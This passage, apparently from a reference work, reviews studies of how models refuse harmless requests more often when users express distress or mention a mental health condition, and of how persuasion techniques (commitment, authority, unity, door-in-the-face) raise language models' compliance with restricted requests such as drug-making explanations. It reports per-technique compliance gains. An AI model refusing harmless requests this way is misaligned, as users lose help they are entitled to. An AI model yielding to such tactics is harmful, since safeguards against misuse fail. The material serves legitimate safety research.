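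The baselines differ because the control prompts are worded differently. Every control asked the same models about the same substances, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. This 38-point spread, which came from wording the researchers treated as background, is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles they were testing.

The control for commitment is especially useful because, in the published example, it is just the request with nothing around it. It succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts that used authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. Praising the model produced 26% compliance, so the 7-point gain for liking doesn't show that flattery works better than just asking. The liking prompts also gave the model a role to play, which may have lowered compliance by more than the praise raised it. Adding praise to the bare request would test flattery more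 directly.

The same comparison complicates the result for unity. In the published example, the control request comes from a stranger and the test request from a relative. The model complied with the relative's request 45% of the time, about the same as the 47% for the bare request. Perhaps mentioning a stranger made the model less likely to comply, and replacing the stranger with a relative merely removed that effect.

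The principles are also hard to rank because each had only one pair of prompts. With 9,000 conversations for each version, the 7-point gain for liking has a margin of error of about 1 point. That margin covers random variation in replies to those two prompts and is little help in predicting the effect of a different compliment.

Results for single requests can also differ greatly from the average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that for one substance, the prompt involving the relative raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. That 60-percentage-point gain is almost three times the pooled gain for unity.

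Ranking the principles would require many wordings of each and a common baseline. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used such a design with harmless instructions. The researchers wrote 400 short phrases covering 13 strategies, about 30 per strategy. They gave models two contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces it. Without an added phrase, the models usually tried to do both. The researchers then put a phrase before the second instruction and recorded whether the model now favoured that instruction. They repeated this with 50 pairs of instructions, each in both orders.

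Geng and colleagues found that the strategies ranked in much the same order for all five models they tested, which suggests that a stable ranking is possible. But they chose harmless instructions to keep refusals out of the measurement, so their ranking may not carry over to restricted requests.

### Praise, kinship and politeness

Neither Wharton study builds on Brown and Levinson's theory. The following mapping is this reference's own reading.

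| Principle | Gain in points | Relation to politeness theory |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 7 | Positive politeness: praise meets the wish to be approved of |
| Unity | 22 | Positive politeness: kinship is a kind of shared membership |
| Reciprocity | 7 | Partly positive politeness: a favour is a gift, but it also creates a debt |
| Social proof | 19 | Not politeness, though it makes the request seem like a smaller imposition |
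| Authority | 10 | Not politeness: it changes who is asking |
| Scarcity | 9 | Not politeness: it adds urgency |
| Commitment | 36 | Not politeness: it relies on an earlier answer |

Praise and claimed kinship both fit Brown and Levinson's list of positive-politeness strategies, which includes expressing admiration and claiming common ground. But praise raised compliance by 7 points and kinship by 22, so belonging to the category doesn't predict how much a prompt will raise compliance.

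One possible reason is that calling someone a relative does two things. It lowers D, the social distance in the formula W = D + P + R, and if the claim is true, it also gives the hearer information about the asker, such as whether they can be trusted. A compliment tells the hearer almost nothing about the person giving it. On this reading, unity combines politeness with a factual claim, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

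Authority and social proof also change terms in the formula. The hearer has less power over an eminent asker, which lowers P, and a request that many people make seems like a smaller imposition, which lowers R. Both can also be relevant to whether a model should comply. If students routinely study a procedure, explaining it may do less harm. A model that gives weight to such a claim may be judging risk, perhaps badly, rather than yielding to social pressure.

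The three principles with some positive politeness had an average gain of 12 points, compared with 18.5 for the other four. Excluding commitment lowers the second average to 12.7. These averages have all the problems of the individual gains, but they provide no evidence that politeness caused the gains.

None of the seven principles is a form of negative politeness, such as apologising, hedging or giving the hearer an easy way to refuse. The researchers also matched the tone of each control to its test prompt, which would remove any effect of general courtesy. The experiment therefore can't show whether wording like "sorry to bother you, but could you possibly" makes a model more likely to comply with a restricted request.

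*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence each other, also uses Cialdini's principles and makes a similar distinction. It counts flattery as persuasion but explicitly excludes "ordinary politeness or professional courtesy".

### The pilot on GPT-4o mini

The 2026 experiment followed a pilot that found much larger effects. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested the same seven principles on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model that did not reason before answering. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They ran each combination of request, principle and prompt type 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in total, and scored each one yes or no.

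Average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, with principle | Drug, control | Drug, with principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 | 72.4 | 4.7 | 95.2 |
| Commitment | 18.8 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Liking | 28.3 | 49.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 | 85.1 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
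| Social proof | 90.4 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Unity | 2.1 | 46.5 | 29.6 | 54.2 |

Praise raised compliance with the insult request by 21 points but had no effect on the drug request. There was almost no room for an increase, because the liking control, which contained no praise of the model, already succeeded 99.9% of the time. The bare drug request, which served as the control for commitment, succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Something in the supposedly neutral wording of the liking control therefore raised compliance by 99 points.

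Its polite lead-in, which asked for a favour, can't be the whole explanation, because the control for unity also had one and its rate was 29.6%.

Some controls contradicted the principle being tested instead of just omitting it. In the insult conversations, the control for authority cited someone who knew nothing about AI, and the control for scarcity said that there was unlimited time. If such wording reduced compliance, the measured gain overstates how much the persuasive prompts increased it.

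The same principle could also take different forms. In the pilot, unity meant telling the model that it understood the user and felt like family, which expressed feeling as well as claiming kinship. In the 2026 example, the prompt just identified the asker as a relative. The two gains for unity were therefore measured with different kinds of wording as well as on different models.

Meincke and colleagues then tested three more insults and two more regulated drugs on GPT-4o mini, in another 70,000 conversations. The average gain fell to 28 points. Commitment was still the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed.

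They also tested all seven requests with each of the seven principles on the larger GPT-4o, making 49 comparisons. In 12 of them the control prompt always succeeded, and in 10 neither the control prompt nor the persuasion prompt ever did. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

That 10-point gain leaves out 22 comparisons in which persuasion made no difference or could not have raised compliance. If those count as zero, the average gain across all 49 comparisons is about 6 points, compared with about 31 for GPT-4o mini. Wording that was very effective on GPT-4o mini therefore had little effect on a larger model from the same company.

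Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller, 16-point gain in 2026 partly to reasoning models and partly to the absence of the insult request, which they consider easier. New prompts, a different scoring scale and the deliberate choice of borderline substances could also have contributed. Comparing the two gains therefore doesn't show how quickly models are becoming harder to persuade, although the GPT-4o results suggest that resistance can increase a lot between models.

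### Models that notice flattery

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, and some of this text refers to the persuasion. One example includes the line, "The user is trying to butter me up." Meincke and colleagues compare this to the way people become less susceptible to a sales technique once they recognise it.

When a model detects a persuasion tactic, the tactic can do more than lose its advantage. In Dolan's article, Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance rates "plummet" when this happens. Newer models might respond that time pressure won't work on them, so the researchers made the pressure less obvious.

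The researchers developed their prompts with some knowledge of which ploys models would detect, so the 16-point gain probably reflects fairly subtle persuasion. Crude flattery or an obviously false deadline might have less effect, or might even make a refusal more likely. Brown and Levinson's theory also allows for this, since it treats positive politeness as risky.

When a model mentions flattery in its reasoning and then refuses, the flattery may not have caused the refusal. The model may have been going to refuse anyway and mentioned the flattery along with its other reasons. Researchers could test this by comparing subtle and obvious versions of the same compliment and checking whether the version that the model mentions more often also leads to more refusals.

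### The "parahuman" explanation

Meincke and colleagues (2025) call these responses "parahuman", which they define as closely mimicking human motivation and behaviour. They don't claim that models have feelings. A parahuman model acts as if it wanted to please a friend or follow an expert.

Their explanation starts with pretraining. Human text contains many passages in which someone obeys an instruction that follows an expert's title, or does a favour after a compliment. A model trained to predict such text may be more likely to comply when the same cues appear in a prompt. Post-training could then strengthen the pattern, because raters tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers.

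The pilot paper makes a separate prediction for each principle. For liking, it suggests that praise followed by a request "likely" occurs often in the training text, and that a model can learn from this that praise precedes cooperation. For reciprocity, it suggests that people often agree to requests from someone who has done them a favour.

The experiments tested the last step of this account by varying the cues in prompts, and finished assistants complied more often when the cues were present. Because the researchers controlled the wording, the differences in compliance between test and control prompts are causal effects of that wording. This is stronger causal evidence than the correlations from Wikipedia and Random Acts of Pizza.

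The earlier steps remain assumptions. The researchers didn't count how often praise precedes a request in a corpus, or how often people then agree. The pizza requests and donation conversations give these steps only limited support. The experiments also didn't include base models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

The size of the effects is also hard to explain as simple imitation. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in the pilot were about ten times as large as is typical in social-science experiments. A model that reproduced human rates of compliance should show effects of roughly human size. The effects could be larger if cues in the text also signal other things, such as an existing friendship.

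Meincke and colleagues also argue that, since persuasion works on models that reason, the susceptibility must lie below the level of explicit reasoning. That doesn't follow, because a model could reason its way to compliance, for example by concluding that a common classroom question is probably harmless. Testing the argument would require running the same model on the same prompts with reasoning switched on and off.

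Commitment has a simpler explanation than a wish to be consistent. The model's first answer stays in the conversation as an example of the kind of reply to give next. An earlier exchange isn't enough by itself to raise compliance. When Jordan put a harmless factual question before a different kind of borderline request, compliance fell on all nine models tested, including the three in the 2026 experiment. The gain from commitment therefore probably depends on the first request closely resembling the second. Jordan's main experiment reverses the sequence, with a smaller request following a large one that the model refused.

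Models may also reproduce psychology experiments from their training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated the set-up of Solomon Asch's well-known conformity experiments with three models, which answered simple perceptual questions after a unanimous group had given the wrong answer. The models almost never followed the group when the prompt didn't identify the experiment. Naming it made no real difference to two Llama models but produced conformity in the third model, gpt-oss-120B.

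This explanation fits the Wharton results less well, because their prompts used the principles without naming them. But Cialdini's principles are among the best-known ideas in popular psychology, and a model might recognise an example without its label. The conformity result also shows that a social cue that influences people doesn't necessarily influence models, even when the training text contains many accounts of its effect on people.

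Meincke and Shapiro say in Dolan's article that telling a model that a survey of people supports a request makes it more likely to comply, whereas a survey of AIs has no effect. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that learned from human text, because text about what most people do is far more common than text about what most AIs do. The pilot fits less neatly, because its insult prompt for social proof gave a statistic about other language models, and raising that figure from 8% to 92% increased compliance from 90.4% to 95.8%.

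## Asking for less after a refusal

People who have just refused a large favour are often more willing to grant a smaller one. Fundraisers and salespeople use this in the door-in-the-face technique, which is the reverse of the commitment technique, where they start with a small request and then ask for more.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one, in a 1975 experiment at Arizona State University. They asked some students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 16.7% agreed. They asked other students to volunteer at a detention centre for two hours a week over two years. When those students refused, the researchers asked them to make the zoo trip instead, and 50.0% agreed. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*,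 and SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* reports almost the same pattern among 410 people on a campus in Cologne.

The average effect is smaller than the 33-point gap found in 1975. Jordan cites meta-analyses (combined results from many experiments) that found correlations between 0.07 and 0.15. The latest, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), gives 0.14 for agreeing to the second request and 0.08 for carrying it out. If a third of people agree overall and the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.14 is a gap of about 13 percentage points, and the 1975 gap is a correlation of about 0.35.

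### What refusing costs

Refusing threatens the asker's positive face, but it can also damage the refuser's. Someone who turns down charity work may look selfish. In Goffman's terms, the refuser has committed a small offence and needs to correct it, and agreeing to a smaller request is an easy way to do so.

Psychologists have proposed several other explanations:

- **Reciprocal concessions.** The asker has given ground, so the other person feels obliged to give some too. This was Cialdini's explanation.
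- **Contrast.** One Saturday seems like very little after a request for a year of weekends.
- **Guilt.** Refusing makes people feel guilty, and agreeing to the second request relieves it.
- **Social responsibility.** Refusing reminds people that they ought to help those in need.

Concession and contrast are hard to separate, because a smaller request involves both. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrate this with the comic-strip couple Blondie and Dagwood. Blondie asks to keep a new hat, dress and shoes, and Dagwood refuses. She then asks to keep only the hat, which costs him less and looks like a sacrifice on her part.

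In *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011) held the concession and the contrast constant. An experimenter asked female students in France to help a charity every weekend for at least a year, and everyone refused. The experimenter then asked them to help for one Saturday. The versions of the experiment differed only in a remark that came with the large request.

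| Large request | Agreed to one Saturday |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 42 (28.6%) |
| With a remark that refusing was understandable | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| With no remark | 22 of 42 (52.4%) |
| With a remark that refusing was hard to understand | 31 of 42 (73.8%) |

The technique stopped working when the asker excused refusals in advance. Concession and contrast can't explain this by themselves, since both were the same in the last three rows, and neither can a general duty to help the needy. The result fits both face-work and guilt, and Terrier and colleagues don't claim to separate them. They also had no group that heard the disapproving remark without the large request, so some of the rise to 73.8% could have come from ordinary pressure that would also have worked with a single request.

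Refusing a second request can be uncomfortable even when it is no smaller than the first. In one experiment in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014), 19 students each asked 15 strangers to fill out a questionnaire and then to mail a letter, two favours that people had rated as about equally large. A third agreed to the questionnaire. Among those who refused, 43% agreed to mail the letter, though the students had expected only 18%. The students never asked anyone only to mail the letter, so the experiment doesn't show that refusing the questionnaire raised compliance. The strangers were already walking towards the post office, and many may have been happy to mail a letter anyway.

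*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that the technique needs a worthy cause and only a brief delay between the two requests. It can also backfire with people who think less concretely, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013).

### Opinions that models sometimes withhold

In August 2026, Jordan tried the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jordan asked for unflattering opinions about kinds of institution, with just one pick per answer, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. In the large version of this request, Jordan told the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.

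There were 60 such pairs, and each small request came at the end of four kinds of conversation:

- **Direct:** the small request alone.
- **After its own large version:** the large request, the model's reply, then the small request.
- **After a harmless question:** a factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer, the model's reply, then the small request.
- **After an unrelated large request:** the large version of a request on another subject, the model's reply, then the small request.

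Jordan ran each combination ten times per model. Two models from other companies rated each final reply without seeing the earlier conversation, and a reply counted as compliant only if both rated it compliant. The small request was worded the same way every time, with no apology or "all right, how about", so the experiment tests the order of the requests without courteous wording.

The effect is the average change per request:

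effect = (1/60) × Σ (compliance rate after large version − direct compliance rate)

Suppose a model complies with one request 3 times out of 10 when asked directly and 8 times out of 10 after refusing a larger version of it. Compliance rises by 50 percentage points. If compliance with another request falls from 6 times out of 10 to 5, a drop of 10 points, the average change across the two requests is +20 points.

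The table gives the results for all 60 requests, with compliance in percent and the effect in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | After harmless question | After large version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 (not significant) |
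| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The technique worked on four models and backfired on three. The four it worked on are all Anthropic's, but it backfired on Haiku 4.5, which is also Anthropic's, so the company alone doesn't predict the direction of the effect. Jordan describes the split as between model families, with Opus and Sonnet on one side and Haiku on the other. Newer models didn't consistently gain more, since Opus 4.8 gained less than Opus 4.5.

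The contrast between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most convincing because the two models complied with direct requests at similar rates. For 29 of the 60 requests, compliance rose for Opus 5 and fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no request showed the opposite pattern.

Averaging over many requests matters because the effect varied widely between them. For Opus 5, using 60 requests instead of 10 reduces the margin of error from about 19 points to 9. Running each of the 60 requests ten times instead of once reduces it only from about 13 to 9.

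Opus 5's gain is harder to interpret because the model cleanly refused only 57.5% of the large requests. It often partly answered the others, and may already have named the worst institution. After a clean refusal, it complied with the small request 42.3% of the time, compared with at least 97% when it had not cleanly refused.

The 13-point difference between 42.3% and the overall direct rate of 29.3% understates the gain, because the clean refusals came disproportionately from requests that Opus 5 seldom granted directly. When Jordan compared the two rates on the same requests, the gain was 33.7 points, or 27.0 with each conversation counted equally. Most of the effect therefore seems to remain after a real refusal, though selecting conversations by how the model first replied could bias these estimates.

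Detection of the tactic is one possible reason for the losses. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* warns that the tactic may work less well on people who notice it. But none of the 5,400 replies that followed a large version mentioned a persuasion tactic, which is evidence against detection. It doesn't rule detection out, because a model may not mention everything that affects its answer. In the Wharton study, the remark about being buttered up appeared in the model's reasoning.

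### The harmless opening question

A harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points and by 17.8 on average. The drop was significant on seven of them. On the other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, compliance started so low that it could hardly fall.

A researcher might use the harmless question as the baseline to keep both conversations the same length, but that would change the conclusion for five models. Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time after the large version, 16 points below its direct rate but 13.5 points above its rate after a harmless question. The technique would appear to work on Haiku 4.5, even though it makes the model less likely to comply than a direct request does.

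Jordan doesn't establish why the question had this effect. A factual question and answer might make another factual answer more likely, and an unsupported opinion about an advertising agency wouldn't fit that pattern. The effect didn't appear with requests from public benchmarks, where a harmless opening made little difference or helped slightly, so it isn't a general rule about earlier conversation. The result is also weak evidence about friendly small talk, because these questions were factual.

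### Refusing something else first

The unrelated large requests test whether any refusal would have had the same effect. For example, a model might refuse to rank funeral providers and then receive the request about advertising agencies. Jordan compared this condition with a new set of direct requests and related refusals, so the rates below differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Model | Direct | After unrelated large request | After own large version |
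|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

For Opus 5, the unrelated request accounts for 16.8 points of the rise, and the retreat from a larger version of the same request accounts for another 21.5. For Haiku 4.5, the unrelated request causes a 30.5-point drop and the retreat recovers 12.3 points, for a net drop of 18.2.

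The retreat had a positive effect on all nine models, ranging from 0.7 to 22.8 points and significant on seven. The models differed more in how they responded to an unrelated refusal. Compliance rose on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, barely changed on Opus 4.8, fell on Sonnet 5 by an amount that could be chance, and fell significantly on the other five.

Jordan interprets the common benefit as the value of the concession. But the related request, unlike the unrelated one, also keeps the conversation on one subject. Staying on the subject can't be enough, because the harmless questions did that too and compliance fell. A better control would be a refused request on the same subject that isn't a larger version of the small one, such as a request for an insulting poem about advertising agencies.

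The result for unrelated refusals does not fit well with a face-work explanation of the models' behaviour. A person who feels bad about turning someone down could become more agreeable about any next request, even one on another subject. Only two of the nine models became more agreeable after an unrelated refusal.

### Usable content and explanations

Jordan also took requests from ten public collections that researchers use to test refusals. Most of these requests get the same response every time, so the experiment used only those that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. That left 399 combinations of model and request across six models, each with one conversation per condition.

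None of the six models gained significantly from the technique. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion requests, fell by 13.3 points. That estimate comes from only 30 requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −33.3 to +6.7, so it doesn't show that the technique backfires, but it does make another gain of 36.5 points very unlikely.

Most refused benchmark requests are for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, while the opinion requests are only for a judgement. To test whether this difference matters, Jordan had models rewrite 265 requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, then made each new request four times, in a new conversation each time. For 263 of them, none of the four replies was a clear refusal. The number falls to 257 if replies on which the judges disagreed are counted as refusals.

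Some requests would pass this test by luck. A model that answers a request half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of answering it four times in a row. Jordan estimates from the original refusal rates that about 29 of the 265 requests would have passed even if rewriting had made no difference.

This change is much larger than any that the order of the requests produced, but it isn't persuasion, because someone who asks for a template and receives an explanation of the topic still doesn't have the template. A model may be right to refuse the template and provide the explanation.

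The rewriting changed the wording as well as the content. Jordan notes that the experiment needs a control that paraphrases each request but still asks for usable content. If models refused the paraphrases as often as the originals, that would confirm that the content made the difference.

Evidence that the technique itself works better for explanations and judgements is weaker. In a separate set of benchmark requests, it raised compliance by 20.5 points when the small request asked for an explanation or opinion and lowered compliance by 11.7 points when the small request asked for usable content, but each condition had only one conversation. When Jordan pooled 39 explanation or opinion combinations from five models, the gain shrank to 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +17.7. Jordan therefore doesn't claim a benefit for these benchmark requests.

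### Consistency with an earlier refusal

Jordan suggests that when a user asks for less after a refusal, the model's response tends to be consistent with its reason for refusing. A model that declined to rank advertising agencies because nobody could do so objectively can still give a hedged personal pick without contradicting itself. But if it refused to write instructions because they could do harm, the same reason applies to a shorter set, so it refuses again.

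The reasons models gave for refusing fit this account. Two AI coders agreed that 53 of 60 direct refusals of the opinion requests cited a lack of knowledge, as in "I would be guessing". Another coder read 20 of the benchmark refusals and classified all of them as objections to the act itself. But the two sets of requests differ in many other ways. Jordan had planned to compare the two kinds of refusal within the opinion requests, but couldn't because the first two coders never both classified the same refusal there as a moral objection.

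The account also explains the gains less well than the failures. If the model stays within the scope of its earlier refusal, that refusal wouldn't prevent it from naming an agency. But compliance would then only match the rate for direct requests, whereas Opus 5's more than doubled. Jordan therefore adds a second factor, a reaction to having just refused that varies between model families. On Opus, refusing something extreme may make the modest request look reasonable by comparison, which is the contrast explanation from the human research. This second factor describes the pattern but doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5 reacts so differently from Sonnet 5.

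In a more direct test, the experimenter would write the refusals and insert them into the conversation. One refusal could be "I can't rank these objectively" and another "I don't criticise companies", each followed by the same small request. If the scope of the refusal matters, models should comply more often after the first. Jordan proposes a related experiment that adds or removes an offer of further help at the end of the same refusal.

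Terrier and colleagues removed the effect in people with a remark that refusing was understandable, which suggests another variation to try with Opus 5. If a similar remark also removed the model's gain, its behaviour would look more like face-work. If the gain stayed the same, consistency or contrast would be more plausible explanations.

All the main results come from one narrow family of requests in English. Jordan started with 400 candidates, kept those that Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts, and removed near-duplicates and others to reach 60. Jordan measured the direct rate again in the main experiment, so chance results during selection could not create a false gain. But the selection favoured requests near the limit of what Opus 5 would answer, where its behaviour had the most room to change.

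Other models start refusing at different points. GPT-5.6 Sol already complied every time with 26 of the 60 direct requests, so its compliance rate on those could only fall, but it also fell by 13.5 points on the other 34. Opus 4.8 started at 3.7%, so it had little room to fall. The effect sizes are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models. A fairer comparison would use requests near the point where each model starts refusing, and might also show that the technique works on GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro with other kinds of request.

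## Distress and sentiment in requests to models

Many people believe that a touching story can get a chat assistant to agree to something it would otherwise refuse. In anecdotes and some attack studies, emotional framing made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A touching story usually combines an account of what happened with an expression of feeling. On Random Acts of Pizza, need seemed to matter more than emotional language. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the account from the feeling for models that use written criteria to approve or deny routine requests, such as refunds and insurance claims. They wrote 130 requests that each lacked one required item, so the criteria clearly ruled them out. In one, a falling kitchen cabinet had broken a stand mixer and twelve plates, but the insurer had no proof that the customer owned them.

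The researchers then varied the customer's note. In one version, the customer pleaded, describing their worry and how much the payment would mean. In another, the customer calmly mentioned an unverified bank statement showing the purchase. Compared with a neutral note, emotional notes raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points in any of nine model settings. With reasoning switched off, the made-up claim about the bank statement raised them by 5.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model. Pleading after a denial was no more effective, and the models approved at most 1.9% of those requests.

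The criteria left no room for discretion, so a model with more latitude might respond more to a plea. But if a touching story does change a model's response, the claims in it may have more effect than the emotion.

### Harmless questions asked in distress

Distress could also make a model less helpful. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 512 requests from public collections, half of them harmless and half harmful, and put a short first-person statement before each one. A distressed statement might begin "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed," while its matched control would begin "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." A human rater and GPT-4o together scored the distressed statements in the 48 pairs 2.73 points higher than the controls on a five-point distress scale.

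The researchers used half the requests to develop their method and the other half to test two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The percentages below are averages over three collections of different sizes, and the counts are calculated from each collection's rates.

| | Llama, calm | Llama, distressed | Qwen, calm | Qwen, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 18.23% | 21.35% | 5.73% | 22.92% |
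| The same, out of 128 | 22 | 25 | 8 | 27 |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.52% |

Qwen's increase is 19 requests, but Llama's is only three, which could easily be chance. In one Llama example, the user asks how to write a gripping story that resembles a deception. The calm version gets eight steps of advice, while the distressed version gets a refusal and a suggestion to contact a mental health professional.

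Miao and colleagues define a refusal as any reply without a substantive answer, so reassurance that ignores the question should count. But the figures in the table come from software that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" near the start of a reply. It misses most reassurance without these phrases, and it wrongly counts as a refusal a reply that opens with "I'm sorry you're feeling this way" and then answers the question. Distress probably makes both kinds of reply more common.

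The researchers therefore also classified the replies to distressed harmless requests by content, both for the original prompts, where the distress comes first, and for a second set in which Qwen3-8B had written the distress into the request itself.

| Reply | Llama, distress first | Llama, woven in | Qwen, distress first | Qwen, woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68 | 56 | 49 | 8 |
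| Answer with sympathy | 30 | 27 | 61 | 78 |
| Sympathy without an answer | 5 | 34 | 10 | 36 |
| Explicit refusal | 25 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 128 | 124 | 128 | 124 |

When the distress came first, the software flagged 27 of Qwen's replies as refusals, but only 18 replies left the request unanswered. At least nine of the flagged replies therefore contained an answer, so the rise from 5.73% to 22.92% probably overstates the effect. The size of the true rise is unclear because the researchers checked whether replies answered the request only for the distressed requests.

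When the distress is part of the request, the software makes the opposite error and undercounts refusals. It reports refusal rates of 7.26% for Llama and 5.65% for Qwen, but the models left 33% and 31% of the requests unanswered. Most of these replies offered only sympathy. In politeness terms, the models attended to the user's wish for approval but neglected the request.

This second test has no calm version for comparison, so some of the unanswered requests might have gone unanswered even without the distress. The rewriting may also have made some requests sound more like confessions than questions, and a person might reasonably respond to the distress in those first.

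### Harmful requests

Distress had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests. Llama answered none of the 128 and Qwen answered one. This is evidence against the popular belief, but only for requests that the models almost always refuse, since they also refused every calm version. The experiment provides little evidence about borderline requests like those in the Wharton study.

When Qwen restated each distressed request in neutral words and then answered its own restatement, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 7.81%. Removing the distress can't fully explain the rise, because the calm versions had a compliance rate of zero. The restatement probably also changed the wording of the harmful request itself, so the result doesn't show that distress protects against misuse.

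### Telling a model about a mental health condition

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are much smaller than the models behind the main commercial assistants. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested a related disclosure on eight models, including several commercial ones. The models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Before each of 176 tasks, Yildirim added either nothing, a short biography about an office job and ordinary hobbies, or the same biography followed by "I have a mental health condition."

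These are the refusal rates on the harmless tasks for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Opus 4.5 refused 18.2 points more often with the full text than with none, and the biography alone accounts for 10.2 of those points. The rest of the text added 8 points, which is not significant after correction for the number of models tested. Its added effect was not significant for any other model either. The biography alone had a significant effect on Opus and Haiku, which is odd because working as a project coordinator does not make a harmless task riskier.

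The full text also tended to increase refusals on harmful tasks. DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate rose from 47.7% to 61.9%, though most of that increase again came with the biography.

People can disclose a condition without expressing distress. Still, Yildirim's results give no sign that an appeal to vulnerability makes these models more compliant. The results also suggest that any personal preamble can change the refusal rate, so Miao and colleagues had good reason to compare distress with a calm statement rather than with the bare request.

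### Measuring a shift toward refusal

Miao and colleagues also looked for the effect of distress inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last position before the reply begins and used them as follows:

1. They collected activations from the calm requests and noted which requests the model answered and which it refused.
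2. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. They kept the layer with the best predictions, which was layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen.
3. The probe gives each activation a weight. Together the weights define a refusal direction, and moving the activations along it makes the probe's prediction lean more toward refusal.
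4. For each pair of prompts, they subtracted the calm activations from the distressed ones and measured how much of the difference lay along that direction.

The last step uses this formula:

shift = w · (h_distressed − h_calm) / σ

Here w is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and each h is a list of activations. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the calm requests along w, puts the two models on a common scale.

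Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. If the calm prompt produces (2, 1) and the distressed one (3, 1.5), the difference is (1, 0.5). Its component along w is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the shift is 1 / 5 = 0.2.

Distress moved harmless requests slightly toward refusal, in line with the replies. The average shift was 0.16 in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. For harmful requests, the shift was close to zero (−0.04 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen).

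The probe predicts refusals almost perfectly, but that doesn't prove its direction controls them. About half the requests were harmful and the models refused nearly all of those, so a probe that detected harmful subjects would also score well. Pushing the activations one standard deviation along the direction left Qwen's refusals of harmless requests at 5.73%. It raised Llama's from 18.23% to 22.92%, compared with 19.79% for a push in a random direction.

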